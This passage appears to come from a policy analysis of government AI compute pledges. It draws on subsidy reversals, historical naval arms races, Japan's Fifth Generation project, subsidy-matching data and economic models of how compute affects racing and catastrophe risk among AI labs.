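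Work mostly continued on plants already under construction. American capacity to make battery cells and solar cells roughly doubled between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026). But spending on factories had by then dropped to $7 billion, its lowest since early 2023. Capacity alone is a poor measure of the reversal's effect, because changes in spending take a year or more to affect it.

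The loss of the credits cannot explain all of the fall. New announcements of clean technology factories dropped 54% worldwide in a year, and the largest fall from the previous quarter was in China, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *Q3 2026 Update on Global Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2026). The Trump administration had also repealed emissions standards for vehicles and made it harder to get permits for wind farms. Solar and wind lost their credits on the same terms, yet wind investment fell 40% in a year while investment in large solar and storage projects rose 3%. Storage kept its credit for longer, which explains some of the gap, but demand for electricity that companies can bring online quickly, including for data centres, probably explains more.

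The solar figures could also get worse. Developers who started construction before the July 2026 deadline have a reason to finish, so a slump like those that followed each lapse of the wind credit may come later.

### Whether the damage spreads

When a government breaks one promise, companies may doubt its others. The best direct test is by Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*. Many American states required utilities to supply a share of their electricity from renewable sources. Some of these states had earlier passed and then repealed laws to restructure their electricity industries. Fabrizio found that companies invested less in new renewable plants in the states that had repealed these laws, even though the laws were separate from the renewable requirements.

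States that repealed a law may have differed in other ways that discouraged building, such as having utilities with more political influence. But the finding fits what happened in Britain in 2015, when the government cut support for other kinds of low-carbon power after forecasting that it would exceed a cap on the cost to consumers. CCS developers outside the competition told the auditors that those cuts had made them doubt future support for their own projects even before the Treasury withdrew the £1 billion.

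Companies installed no wind capacity in Spain in 2015, according to the infrastructure finance publication IJGlobal. This is weaker evidence because the cuts applied to wind farms as well as solar plants, so the damage was within one programme.

Companies also seem to regain confidence quickly after a reversal. Britain's second competition attracted eight bids nine months after the first collapsed. The American government cut clean energy credits and rewrote Intel's chip grant in the same summer, and the four largest cloud companies have since raised their spending forecasts. These companies depend on neither programme, and Washington's treatment of battery makers probably gives them little reason to avoid a market they want to be in.

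How long investors stay away after a reversal seems to depend heavily on how much their projects need the government. Wind developers returned within a year or two because the credit came back. Investors in British CCS, which could not exist without public money, waited nine years. Investors in Spanish solar waited about six years, until it could nearly pay for itself. The European study describes the mistrust after retroactive cuts as lasting, but its data end in 2017, two years before the Spanish boom. None of the cases shows how long investors would hold back if a government that had broken its promises made an equally generous new offer, because Spain never made one.

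### What carries over to compute

The big cloud companies would build without any subsidy, as Spanish solar developers did after 2019. A European gigafactory is closer to British carbon capture, because its developers need public money to make the project worthwhile. A second or third broken promise could leave Europe waiting years for bidders, or force it to take on risks that companies would have accepted the first time.

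As with Spanish solar, governments pay only after companies have built the gigafactories. But the Spanish guarantee ran for 25 years and the European one may run for only five, so governments have less time to rewrite it. Individual hosting agreements should also be easier to enforce than a general decree, provided investors do not have to spend a decade in foreign courts to collect.

A Spanish solar company could not move its plant abroad, but a data centre company can move or sell its chips unless its contract or export rules forbid it. A government therefore has less reason to make a retroactive cut, because it could be left with a building and a power line but no tenant.

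A higher cost of capital raises the cost of long-lived assets, such as grid connections, more than that of short-lived ones, such as chips. DiaCore's *The impact of risks in renewable energy investments* (2016) found that the cost of capital for onshore wind in 2014 ranged from 3.5% in Germany to 12% in Greece. Greece was in a debt crisis, so policy risk was only one cause of its higher rate. A grid connection that costs 100 and lasts 20 years has to bring in 7.0 a year at the German rate and 13.4 at the Greek rate, an increase of about 90%. Chips that cost 100 and last five years have to bring in 22.1 a year at the German rate and 27.7 at the Greek rate, an increase of about 25%. A government with a poor record may therefore have to pay for more of the power lines and buildings itself.

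Subsidy deadlines are likely to affect prices more in compute than they did in wind power. If several companies rush to buy chips before a deadline, and manufacturers are already selling all they can make, the subsidy raises prices and changes which buyers get the chips. A rival government that knows about the orders but not the deadline could also mistake the rush for a lasting acceleration.

Strong private demand offers less protection if it disappears. Oil companies were eager to build shale plants in 1980, but the largest of them had left within two years. If AI revenues disappoint, or new models need much less compute, companies would cut back just as governments came under pressure to drop their pledges. The companies could sell their chips only into a falling market, and the towns that had built substations for these companies would be in roughly the same position as western Colorado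 in 1982.

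## Whether rival governments match a commitment or give way

Nobody has yet measured how rival governments respond to compute pledges (b in the earlier arithmetic), because the pledges are too recent. Governments made multi-year commitments against rivals long before AI, notably to build warships. Like a data centre, a battleship took years to build, went out of date quickly and was too big to hide.

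### Britain's naval programme of 1889

In May 1889 Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act, which provided £21.5 million for 70 warships, including ten battleships. Parliament normally voted money for ships one year at a time. According to the resolution in the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Naval Defence*), £10 million would instead come straight from the state's main account over seven years, and Parliament would vote the other £11.5 million over five years.

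Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the navy, expected a programme this large to discourage other countries from competing and so save Britain money later. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Naval Defence Bill*, his supporter Colonel Hill repeated the argument that it would show foreign countries "how impossible it is to compete with us".

George Shaw-Lefevre, an opponent, objected that the bill tied Parliament's hands, but this also made the promise believable. Another critic, Sir William Plowden, pointed out that the government's comparison of the fleets expected in 1894 included every ship Britain planned to build by then, but only those that France, Russia and Italy had planned so far. It left out any ships they might build in response. Hamilton answered that Britain could build 50% faster than other nations, so its ships would be ready first.

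The additional money was much less than £21.5 million. Lord Charles Beresford, a naval officer and MP, subtracted £2.85 million for guns and about £9 million for ships that Britain would have had to replace anyway, which left £9.6 million (Hansard). Lord Randolph Churchill, a former chancellor, asked whether five more years of spending at the 1888–89 rate would have cost £22.7 million, more than the whole programme (Hansard). On his figures the additional money, D, was about zero, but foreign governments would have seen the headline figure of £21.5 million.

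Britain was already well ahead of France and Russia when it passed the Naval Defence Act of 1889. According to figures a critic read out in the Commons in May 1889 (Hansard), Britain would have 311,000 tons of armoured ships by April 1890, against 184,000 for France and 73,000 for Russia. Mullins and Beeler (2016), in *The Royal Navy and the 1889 Naval Defence Act*, found that neither the Admiralty's officers nor its civilians were alarmed by French or Russian shipbuilding in the 1880s. The Act is therefore a fairly good test of deterrence, because Britain was the stronger side and was hardly responding to anything its rivals had just done.

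The results looked encouraging for a year. Hansard records Hamilton telling the Commons in June 1890 that France had dropped one planned first-class battleship, and Russia had dropped two armoured cruisers and two sloops. But France had begun seven ships since the Act, four of them small ironclads for coastal defence, and Russia had begun two battleships. Hamilton said that none of this upset his calculations. He was answering an admiral who had asked whether Britain should now build more, so he had some reason to stress the cancellations.

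Shipbuilding over the next few years counted against Hamilton's theory. Late in 1890 France adopted a long-term programme for 24 battleships. It laid down five between 1891 and 1893, and Russia laid down five in the same years. With the two that Hamilton had counted in 1890, the French and Russian total was 12, compared with ten in the British Act. Britain then began another five-year programme over the objections of the prime minister, William Gladstone, who resigned in March 1894. During the 1890s Britain's naval budget roughly doubled, from about £14 million a year to £29 million, and France's grew by more than half. British naval spending rose until 1914 except between 1905 and 1908, according to the International Churchill Society (2017).

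The historian Roger Parkinson's 2008 book argues that the Act caused a naval arms race, according to the summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*. The summary of one chapter, *The 'New' Navies as a Consequence of the Naval Defence Act* (2013), is more careful and leaves open how far the Act intensified a race that was already becoming worldwide. France and Russia became allies between 1891 and 1894, largely because both feared Germany, and they would have built some of those 12 battleships whatever Britain did. The figures therefore can't be used to work out a value of b, but they do rule out Hamilton's prediction that rivals would give up and Britain would save money.

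France and Russia had reason to keep building warships even though they could not overtake Britain. Admiral Sir Vesey Hamilton's *Naval Administration* (1896) described the accepted basis for British building as a fleet equal to those of the next two powers combined, so a rival who knew this could be sure of staying behind. But a second-place fleet was still worth having because it could protect a coast, threaten British trade or strengthen an alliance, and the same is probably true of an AI cluster that is second to a rival's.

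### Germany's navy laws

Germany bound itself more tightly than Britain did. Its navy law of 1898 fixed the fleet at 19 battleships and required each one to be replaced after 25 years. A second law in 1900 raised the number to 38. Parliament could no longer refuse a replacement without changing the law.

The German promise also covered obsolescence, which a compute pledge in pounds does not. The 1900 law fixed the number of ships without limiting their cost. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a larger and faster battleship that made existing ones obsolete. Germany could replace its small old ships with dreadnoughts under the same law, at several times the price. A navy law of 1908 shortened a battleship's life to 20 years, which brought the replacements forward. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) describes how the building rate rose from three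 large ships a year to four for the next four years.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted two German capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for every three British ones. He thought a fleet of that size would do so much damage in a war that Britain would prefer to accept Germany as an equal. He was betting that Britain, with an empire to guard, would not match Germany's shipbuilding.

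For most of a decade the bet seemed sound. Bönker says that until well after 1906 British planners worried more about France and Russia. By 1906 Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet, and Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France and was about to do the same with Russia, so it could concentrate on Germany. In 1909 the British government proposed four new battleships and a "contingent" four more. The Spectator (1909) contrasted the contingent four with a definite decision. After a public outcry the government ordered all eight and raised taxes to pay for them, which led to a constitutional crisis.

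In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, told the Commons that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than the existing German law allowed and build two more for every ship Germany added. In the earlier notation this is a promise of b = +2, so each additional German ship would leave Germany one ship further behind. Churchill offered to skip a year's building if Germany did the same. Within months, Germany passed another navy law that added three battleships.

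When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26, or 58% as many. This was well short of Tirpitz's target of two-thirds. Bönker argues that Britain had won almost as soon as the open race began, and that clear-headed observers in both countries knew it. German naval leaders struggled to admit this before the war.

The naval law made Germany's promise believable but also hard to drop, because shipyards, navy leagues and political parties had come to support it and Tirpitz could block any compromise with Britain. Germany built more slowly after 1911, when the yearly rate fell to two or three ships and the army took more of the money, but it never formally gave up the target. Its weakness was in raising money. The German economy was by then at least as large as Britain's, but the government struggled to pass new taxes and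 also had to pay for an army.

The British knew from Germany's published naval law exactly how many ships to plan for, but not how fast Germany was building them. The panic of 1909 began when they suspected that German yards had secretly sped up, and Britain responded by ordering eight battleships. By most accounts, Germany had placed a few orders early but finished no ships sooner than the law implied.

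### Ships that America gave up

The best evidence that a large commitment can end a race comes from a naval programme that the United States later abandoned. In August 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, to be started within three years. Entry into the First World War delayed the work because the navy needed destroyers more urgently, and most of the big ships were still incomplete in 1921.

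Britain and Japan at first matched the Americans. In 1920 Japan approved a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and by 1921 its navy was taking about a third of the national budget. Britain ordered four huge battlecruisers in October 1921.

On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 US capital ships. Half were new ships on which the United States had already spent about $330 million. In return he asked Britain to scrap 19 ships and Japan 17. The treaty that followed in February 1922 kept most of his plan. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each, and it stopped nearly all new building for ten years.

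The half-built American ships were useful in the bargaining because Britain and Japan could see them and could not afford to keep up if the United States finished them. But it might not have finished them, since many in Congress wanted to stop paying, so Hughes was partly bargaining away ships he was about to lose anyway. His government also knew Japan's position unusually well, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions and learned that Japan would accept 60% of the American tonnage when its delegates were asking for 70%.

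The American law was also easier to give up than the German one. The 1916 Act listed ships to start, Congress voted the money each year, and nothing in the law required a permanent fleet of a certain size. Hughes could drop the programme without overturning a statute that an industry and several political parties were defending. By the earlier standard for cancellation penalties, the American promise was firm enough for rivals to take seriously, but the government could still trade it away.

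Some naval competition continued under the treaty. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the powers soon built more of them, so some of the money saved on capital ships went to other warships. A second treaty in 1930 limited cruisers further, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the earlier treaty, and the limits on battleships lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

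In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers for AI, which would reason by formal logic and have many processors working at once. Western reports put the budget at about $850 million. By the time the project ended in 1994, Japan had spent a little under ¥57 billion, probably less than half the reported budget.

Other governments began or expanded programmes of their own. The table lists the largest, with one American programme that was already running.

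| Programme | Years | Money | Connection with Japan's plan | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Very High Speed Integrated Circuit Program | 1980–90 | About $1bn | None at the start, since it began two years earlier | Faster military chips, and a language that engineers still use to design chips |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–93 | About $1bn | Officials used Japan's plan to win money from Congress | Parallel computers and military planning software, but no machine intelligence |
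| Britain's Alvey Programme | 1984–90 | About £350m, £200m of it public | Followed an official mission to Japan in October 1981 | Joint research by universities and companies |
| European ESPRIT programme | 1983–98 | About 1.5bn ECU in its first five years, half of it public | The Commission was planning with companies before 1982 | Cross-border research and common standards |

Britain's Alvey programme is the clearest response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Japan had invited Britain to take part, and officials went to Tokyo to look into it, but the British government chose a national programme instead. Sweden set up its Institute of Computer Science in 1985, partly in response to the Japanese project's research centre.

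Japan's plan only partly explains the American programme. The US Defense Department's research agency already wanted to fund faster machines and better AI, and Japan's plan helped it persuade Congress. Without that plan, the agency would probably have started a smaller programme. In Europe, officials and a dozen large electronics companies had been discussing joint research since about 1980, and they were at least as worried about IBM as about Japan.

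Strategic Computing, Alvey and the first phase of ESPRIT were together worth about $2.7 billion at the exchange rates of the time. Even if only a fifth of that was a response to Japan, the response was larger than Japan's total spending on its project. This rough guess suggests that b was above 1. The governments were responding to the 1982 announcement, and they had spent most of their own money before anyone could see what Japan had built.

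Japan's Fifth Generation project produced working machines with hundreds of processors, but it failed commercially as cheap general-purpose computers improved faster. Japan's rivals had little more success in protecting what they had feared losing. Britain's Alvey programme did not save the country's computer industry, and in 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies in the Japanese project, bought 80% of ICL, the main British computer maker. The lesson for compute pledges is that an oversold programme can provoke rivals as much as one that delivers what it promised, while giving its owner little in return.

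### Counting subsidies that follow subsidies

Economists have looked for matching across thousands of subsidies, because single cases leave room for argument. Most of the data comes from Global Trade Alert, a Swiss-based group that records government measures affecting trade. Its *Subsidies and market access* (2021) gave an early estimate that a set of subsidies in one economy typically brings "copycat" subsidies from another about six months later.

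Working with the IMF, the group then built a database of industrial policies. *The return of industrial policy in data* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) found that governments' measures correlated with earlier measures by other governments in the same sector. An earlier version of the paper reported that when China, the EU or the United States subsidised a product, there was a 74% chance that one of the others would subsidise it within a year.

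Martín Espejo's *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (2026) extends the count to 2024. For each pair of the three economies, it measures the share of one economy's subsidies that came within twelve months of the other's subsidy for the same product. That share was roughly a third to two-thirds between 2009 and 2016. From 2020 it often exceeded 60–80%, especially when China or the United States had gone first. Almost all of the subsidies were still in force a year after they began, so followers were generally adding to existing support.

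Martín Espejo describes this as escalation, but it is weaker evidence of that than it looks. Suppose that two governments ignore each other and each subsidises a given product λ times a year on average, at random moments. The chance that one subsidised it in the twelve months before a given subsidy by the other is 1 − e^(−λ).

| Subsidies per product per year (λ) | Share that "follow" within twelve months by chance |
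|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 78% |

Two governments that each subsidise a product about once a year would appear to follow each other nearly two-thirds of the time by chance alone. This chance share rises as subsidies become more common. Martín Espejo counts about 1,100 selective measures a year before 2020 and nearly 1,900 by 2022–2024. If that growth raised each government's average from 0.6 to just over 1 subsidy per product per year, the chance share would rise from 45% to about 65%, much like the increase he reports.

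The data on China makes the problem worse. The IMF working paper *Industrial Policy since the Great Financial Crisis* (2025) notes that most Chinese subsidies in the database come from companies' annual disclosures. If Chinese companies report support for a product every year, any American subsidy for it will come within twelve months of a Chinese one.

Governments also respond to the same events. In the first two months of the recent war in the Middle East, they announced at least 305 measures because of it, including export bans on energy and fertiliser, according to *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026). Many of those measures will look like replies to one another, even though the war prompted them. The chip shortage of 2021 also led many governments to act at once, and the release of ChatGPT in November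 2022 persuaded many finance ministries at the same time that they needed more compute. Jakubik and colleagues still conclude that countries frequently follow one another's subsidies and risk a costly arms race that leaves everyone worse off.

*Industrial Policy since the Great Financial Crisis* tries to separate governments' reactions to each other from their responses to shared shocks. It uses regressions on products in 75 jurisdictions from 2009 to 2023 to test whether a country adds measures for a product when other countries that export a lot of it already have many. The regressions control for anything that changes across a whole country in a given year, anything that changes for a product worldwide in a given year, such as a shortage, and lasting differences in which products each country supports.

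Governments appear to have shifted from giving way to matching. Until 2014–2020, a country added about 0.38 fewer measures for each additional measure abroad, with foreign measures weighted by the size of the exporters. It added 0.16 more in 2015–2021 and 0.45 more in 2017–2023.

That is the best evidence of matching in the data, but two features of the test weaken it. First, the periods 2014–2020 and 2015–2021 share six of their seven years, so the sign changed because 2021 replaced 2014, and a single year of pandemic policy may account for much of the reversal. Second, once the test controls for product and year, the measure of foreign support differs between countries only because it leaves out each country's own exports and subsidies, so the estimate depends on rather small differences.

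Another IMF paper, *Shaping Innovation* (2026), estimates how government support for an industry affects patenting. To separate that effect from the industry's own prospects, it uses support prompted by retaliation against another government's policy. This method works only if retaliation is common enough to predict subsidies. On average, the policies did not raise patent applications by domestic inventors over four years, but foreign inventors filed more for a time, perhaps to protect their technology before the newly supported companies caught up. Foreign companies, like foreign governments, can evidently respond to a commitment.

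### Equal counts, unequal money

Counting subsidy measures gives a small grant the same weight as funding for a chip factory. Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, instead estimated how much money was spent. Worldwide, subsidies to advanced-technology industries rose from about 0.5% of those industries' value added in 2015 to 1.8% in 2023. China accounted for most of the increase. In the EU and the United States, more of the new money went to other industries, such as agriculture and minerals.

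Their model estimates that if only China had raised its subsidies, its exports of strategic goods would have grown by about 12% in the long run. If only the EU or only the United States had done so, its exports of these goods would have grown by about 2%. China's gain is largely the same when every country's subsidies are included, which means that the others did not match China where it mattered most. Together, the subsidies leave the world slightly poorer because they cost more than they add to wages.

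*Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026) found that by 2025–26 the share of subsidy measures aimed at strategic technologies had reached 98% in China, 76% in the United States and 70% in the EU. This looks inconsistent with the estimates by Rotunno and colleagues, but Martín Espejo counts measures, while they estimate the value of subsidies up to 2023 and leave out tax credits, the largest American support for chip factories. The United States and the EU seem to have matched China's choice of industries sooner than the size of its subsidies.

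Martín Espejo describes one fairly clear reaction. European governments feared that the American Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 would draw clean-technology investment across the Atlantic, and the EU soon adopted its own law to support clean-technology factories. The EU's Chips Act of September 2023, which aimed to mobilise €43 billion, came after the American chip law, though the chip shortage of 2021 was also a reason for both. Hashimzade and Sun regard this kind of sequence as consistent with their model, in which one government's subsidy encourages the other's, but it is equally consistent with both governments being alarmed by the same events.

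Matching a rival's pledge also does not ensure that anyone builds. Germany promised Intel nearly €10 billion for a €30 billion chip factory at Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025, along with a €4.6 billion plant in Poland. A rival government that had raised its budget in response would have been matching a subsidy for a factory that was never built.

### What makes a rival match

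Whether a rival can match a commitment depends more on its government's spare money than on the size of its economy. Before 1914, Germany had the industry to keep up with Britain in the naval race but not the tax revenue. Japan was spending a third of its budget on the navy in 1921 and could not sustain it. Most governments lack the means even to start matching a large power. *Industrial Policy since the Great Financial Crisis* compares 77 economies with their neighbours and finds that nearly two-thirds have both a relatively small tax base and a relatively small home market, while only 16% are relatively large in both. A compute pledge by a large power should therefore draw matching pledges from one or two others, while most countries give way or look for a partner.

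A rival is also less likely to give way when it has more to lose. Britain imported much of its food by sea, so a German fleet threatened its survival, and it built more than one ship for each one Germany built. A strong fleet was valuable to Germany but not essential. A government that thinks AI will decide its military position is in a similar situation to Britain's, so a pledge is unlikely to deter it.

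A rival can also match what it fears the other side is building rather than what actually exists, as Britain did in 1909 and several governments did in 1982. Publishing construction and spending figures, as suggested earlier, would reduce this risk too. But the figures also help a rival that has decided to match, as the published German naval laws helped Britain, so publishing them calms a race only if they are less alarming than the rumours.

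Some replies involve no spending. Martín Espejo's study of 2009–2024 found that governments often answer a foreign subsidy with a barrier to imports from the country that paid it. By 2023–2024, in several pairings among the three large economies, more than half of new import barriers came within a year of such a subsidy. Some of that overlap could be chance, but tariffs on subsidised Chinese goods are hardly a coincidence. For compute, governments can reply in a similar way with export controls on chips. A rival that blocks the other side's supply lowers total compute without spending much, though the other side may then pay for its own chip industry.

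The closest thing to a test for compute itself came in early 2025. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate alongside President Trump, a private plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Within a week or so, the Bank of China announced ¥1 trillion of finance for the AI industry over five years. This was probably not a response to Stargate, though a count of subsidies would record it as one, because a state bank can hardly plan a programme that large in a few days.

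In February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France and called it the French equivalent of Stargate. The two sums were about the same per inhabitant. Most of the French money was to come from private and foreign investors, so France matched the Stargate announcement at little cost to its treasury. The size of the actual response depends on how much those investors build.

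## Whether cheaper and more certain compute makes labs safer or faster

How a compute pledge affects the race between labs depends on what they do with the compute. A lab with more of it can train a larger model or spend longer testing the model it already has. Economists have built several models of this choice, and the results depend on how hard it is to make capable systems safe, how many labs compete and how risky the technology is. The public AI computers that have opened since 2024 provide a little evidence about who gets the compute in practice.

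### When every lab pays less

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model compute subsidies directly. Each lab buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). Its performance p and its safety s are then

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ.

Safety here means the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so s = 19 means 19 to 1, or a 95% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly more compute improves the results. When either exponent is 0.5, four times the compute doubles the corresponding result. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as systems become more capable. If θ is 0, capability makes no difference to safety, while if θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves its odds of being safe unless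 the lab puts more compute into safety.

A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of the labs' total performance, which is p₁/(p₁ + p₂) for the first of two labs. The winner receives a prize worth 1 unless a disaster occurs, in which case no lab gets the prize and every lab loses d.

If the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and cheaper compute lets each lab use four times as much for both safety and performance. The extra safety work doubles the odds of a safe outcome, but performance also doubles, which divides those odds by 2^θ. Overall, the odds fall by half if θ is 2 and rise by about 40% if θ is 0.5.

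Labs also change how they divide their compute, which weakens the effect. The table shows the model's results for two identical labs when the price of compute halves, using invented numbers. Each lab's loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize, and before the price falls each lab has a 5% chance of causing one.

| θ | Share of compute spent on safety, full price | Same share, half price | Chance of disaster, full price | Chance of disaster, half price |
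|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 24% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 43% | 50% | 9.8% | 10.8% |

When θ is 2, cheaper compute leads the labs to use a larger share of it for safety, but a disaster still becomes more likely. When θ is 0.5, they use a smaller share for safety, but a disaster becomes less likely. A government that judged its subsidy by the share of compute going to safety would therefore be wrong about the subsidy's effect on risk in both cases.

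Jensen and colleagues could not solve their full model analytically, so they tested their claims numerically at a limited number of points. They describe these claims as robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results. The threshold for identical labs is more certain, because the price cancels out of the equations for the labs' best choices when θ equals α/β.

θ is hard to estimate. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety scores on some tests improve with compute roughly as they assume, but say that researchers have studied this far less than performance. A government would also need to know θ for systems that nobody has built yet.

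Most compute pledges give a lab or researcher a fixed amount of computing time rather than lowering the price of every chip. Suppose a lab would have bought 1,000 hours and the government gives it 200. The lab buys 800 and saves the price of the other 200. The next hour costs the same as before, so the lab has no reason to change its plans. In this model, a fixed grant changes what a lab does only if it exceeds what the lab would have bought.

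### Favouring one lab

A government can also subsidise only one lab. In the model, if θ is not too low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely, because the favoured lab improves its performance faster than its safety. As the subsidy grows, the other labs become practically unable to compete. The favoured lab can then spend its cheap compute on safety without worrying about being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero.

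This is the intended outcome in the earlier argument that a secure lead leaves time for safety work, but it depends on the assumption, which Jensen and colleagues point out in a footnote, that the prize for winning is fixed. Under that assumption, a lab that is sure to win gains nothing from a better system. Real labs, however, earn more from better models even when nobody is close behind.

Most governments also cannot afford the required subsidy, as their compute programmes are tiny compared with what the big companies spend. If pledges of that size have any effect, they are probably in the range where subsidising one lab can do harm.

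Choosing which lab to subsidise is also difficult, because the safest choice depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues compare two labs, one twice as productive at performance research, and let the government halve the price of compute for either. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the more productive lab is safest, because it widens the gap between them and reduces competitive pressure on the leader. When θ is higher still, subsidising neither is safest. When θ is low, subsidising the weaker lab can be better, at least if either lab could cause a disaster.

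In the model, subsidising the more careful lab is reliably the safer choice only if its rival greatly underestimates how hard safety is and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the labs differ only in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one. The subsidy relieves the pressure that made that lab careless, and the careful lab does not cut its own safety work much in response. Subsidising the careful lab instead leads its rival to cut corners to keep up.

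To tell a helpful subsidy from a harmful one, a government would have to know how θ compares with α/β and how large a subsidy would make rivals give up. It would also have to know which lab is more productive, how much each fears a disaster, and whether a losing lab could still cause one. It can estimate productivity from published results. The labs' fear of disaster is harder to judge, since every lab applying for public support has a reason to present itself as careful.

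The effect of extra compute also depends on the number of labs. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each lab more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of labs is above or below a critical number. Below that number, the lab that builds advanced AI gains from it on average, while above it labs race even though they expect to lose by it. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Dziuda and one of her co-authors work, extra resources may make development safer when few labs compete, because the labs can put more into safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

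### Adding a lab to the race

Many governments instead use their pledges to create a new competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the number of labs affects their speed, though it does not model subsidies. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into making its models more capable. Reaching the end of this period first improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of every lab.

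Three racing labs would each put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint value would cut that chance to 6%, but they would put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research and take 69 months to finish. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, they would finish in 30 months with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

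Gan explains the difference with a condition for accepting one more month of delay. With N labs, a racing lab slows down only if the month would reduce the danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly rate at which labs discount the future, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a common rule, the labs would slow down whenever a month's delay reduced the danger by at least r, or 0.25%. Three racing labs would slow down only if it reduced the danger by at least 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and 7.5 from the contest for first place.

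Removing the contest alone would close 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs already counted all of the danger they created, removing the contest would close only another 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures, 65%, is a fairer measure of how much the contest explains.

Gan proves the formula, but the months and percentages depend on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs use 50% of their compute for capability research and sets κ to match, so the contest's large share of the 8.3% partly follows from that assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs race as fast as Gan assumes. In surveys, AI researchers' median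 estimates are 5 to 10%, though Gan notes that the figure should be higher in a scenario where AI improves this quickly.

The number of labs changes the result a great deal.

| Racing labs | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

These figures assume a fixed total danger divided among the labs, so adding a lab does not by itself add danger. If each additional lab instead brings as much danger as each existing one, the labs do not necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

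It seems to follow, though Gan does not say so, that a compute pledge speeds up the race more by bringing in a new frontier lab than by helping an existing one. Gan's formulas imply that if a government gave one of three labs 10% more compute throughout and the lab's choices stayed the same, that lab would finish about half a month sooner and its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 34%. A fourth lab with as much compute as the others would push all of them to the maximum.

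Few pledges could support such a lab. In April 2026 the British government gave Cosine, a London start-up, 500,000 GPU hours to train a coding model (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). A GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour, so the 100,000 chips at OpenAI's Abilene site would use that many in five hours. A European gigafactory, with about as many chips as Abilene, could support such a lab if it gave most of its time to one company.

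An additional lab is less worrying if it is not racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances, and the Harris School of Public Policy adds that such a project may encourage private labs to be more careful. The same research suggests that if a lab credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too.

Gan is less optimistic. When one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the labs' value, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. A state-backed lab that held back would therefore probably do some good, but much less than its supporters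 might hope.

### When labs can watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a company can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays behind the point that safety research has reached. Beyond that point, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible.

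Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both companies go at full speed, with pacing, in which companies that are level advance at the speed of safety research. They prove that when the risk of disaster is low, racing is stable but permanent pacing is not. Both are stable when the risk is in a middle range, and only pacing is stable when it is high.

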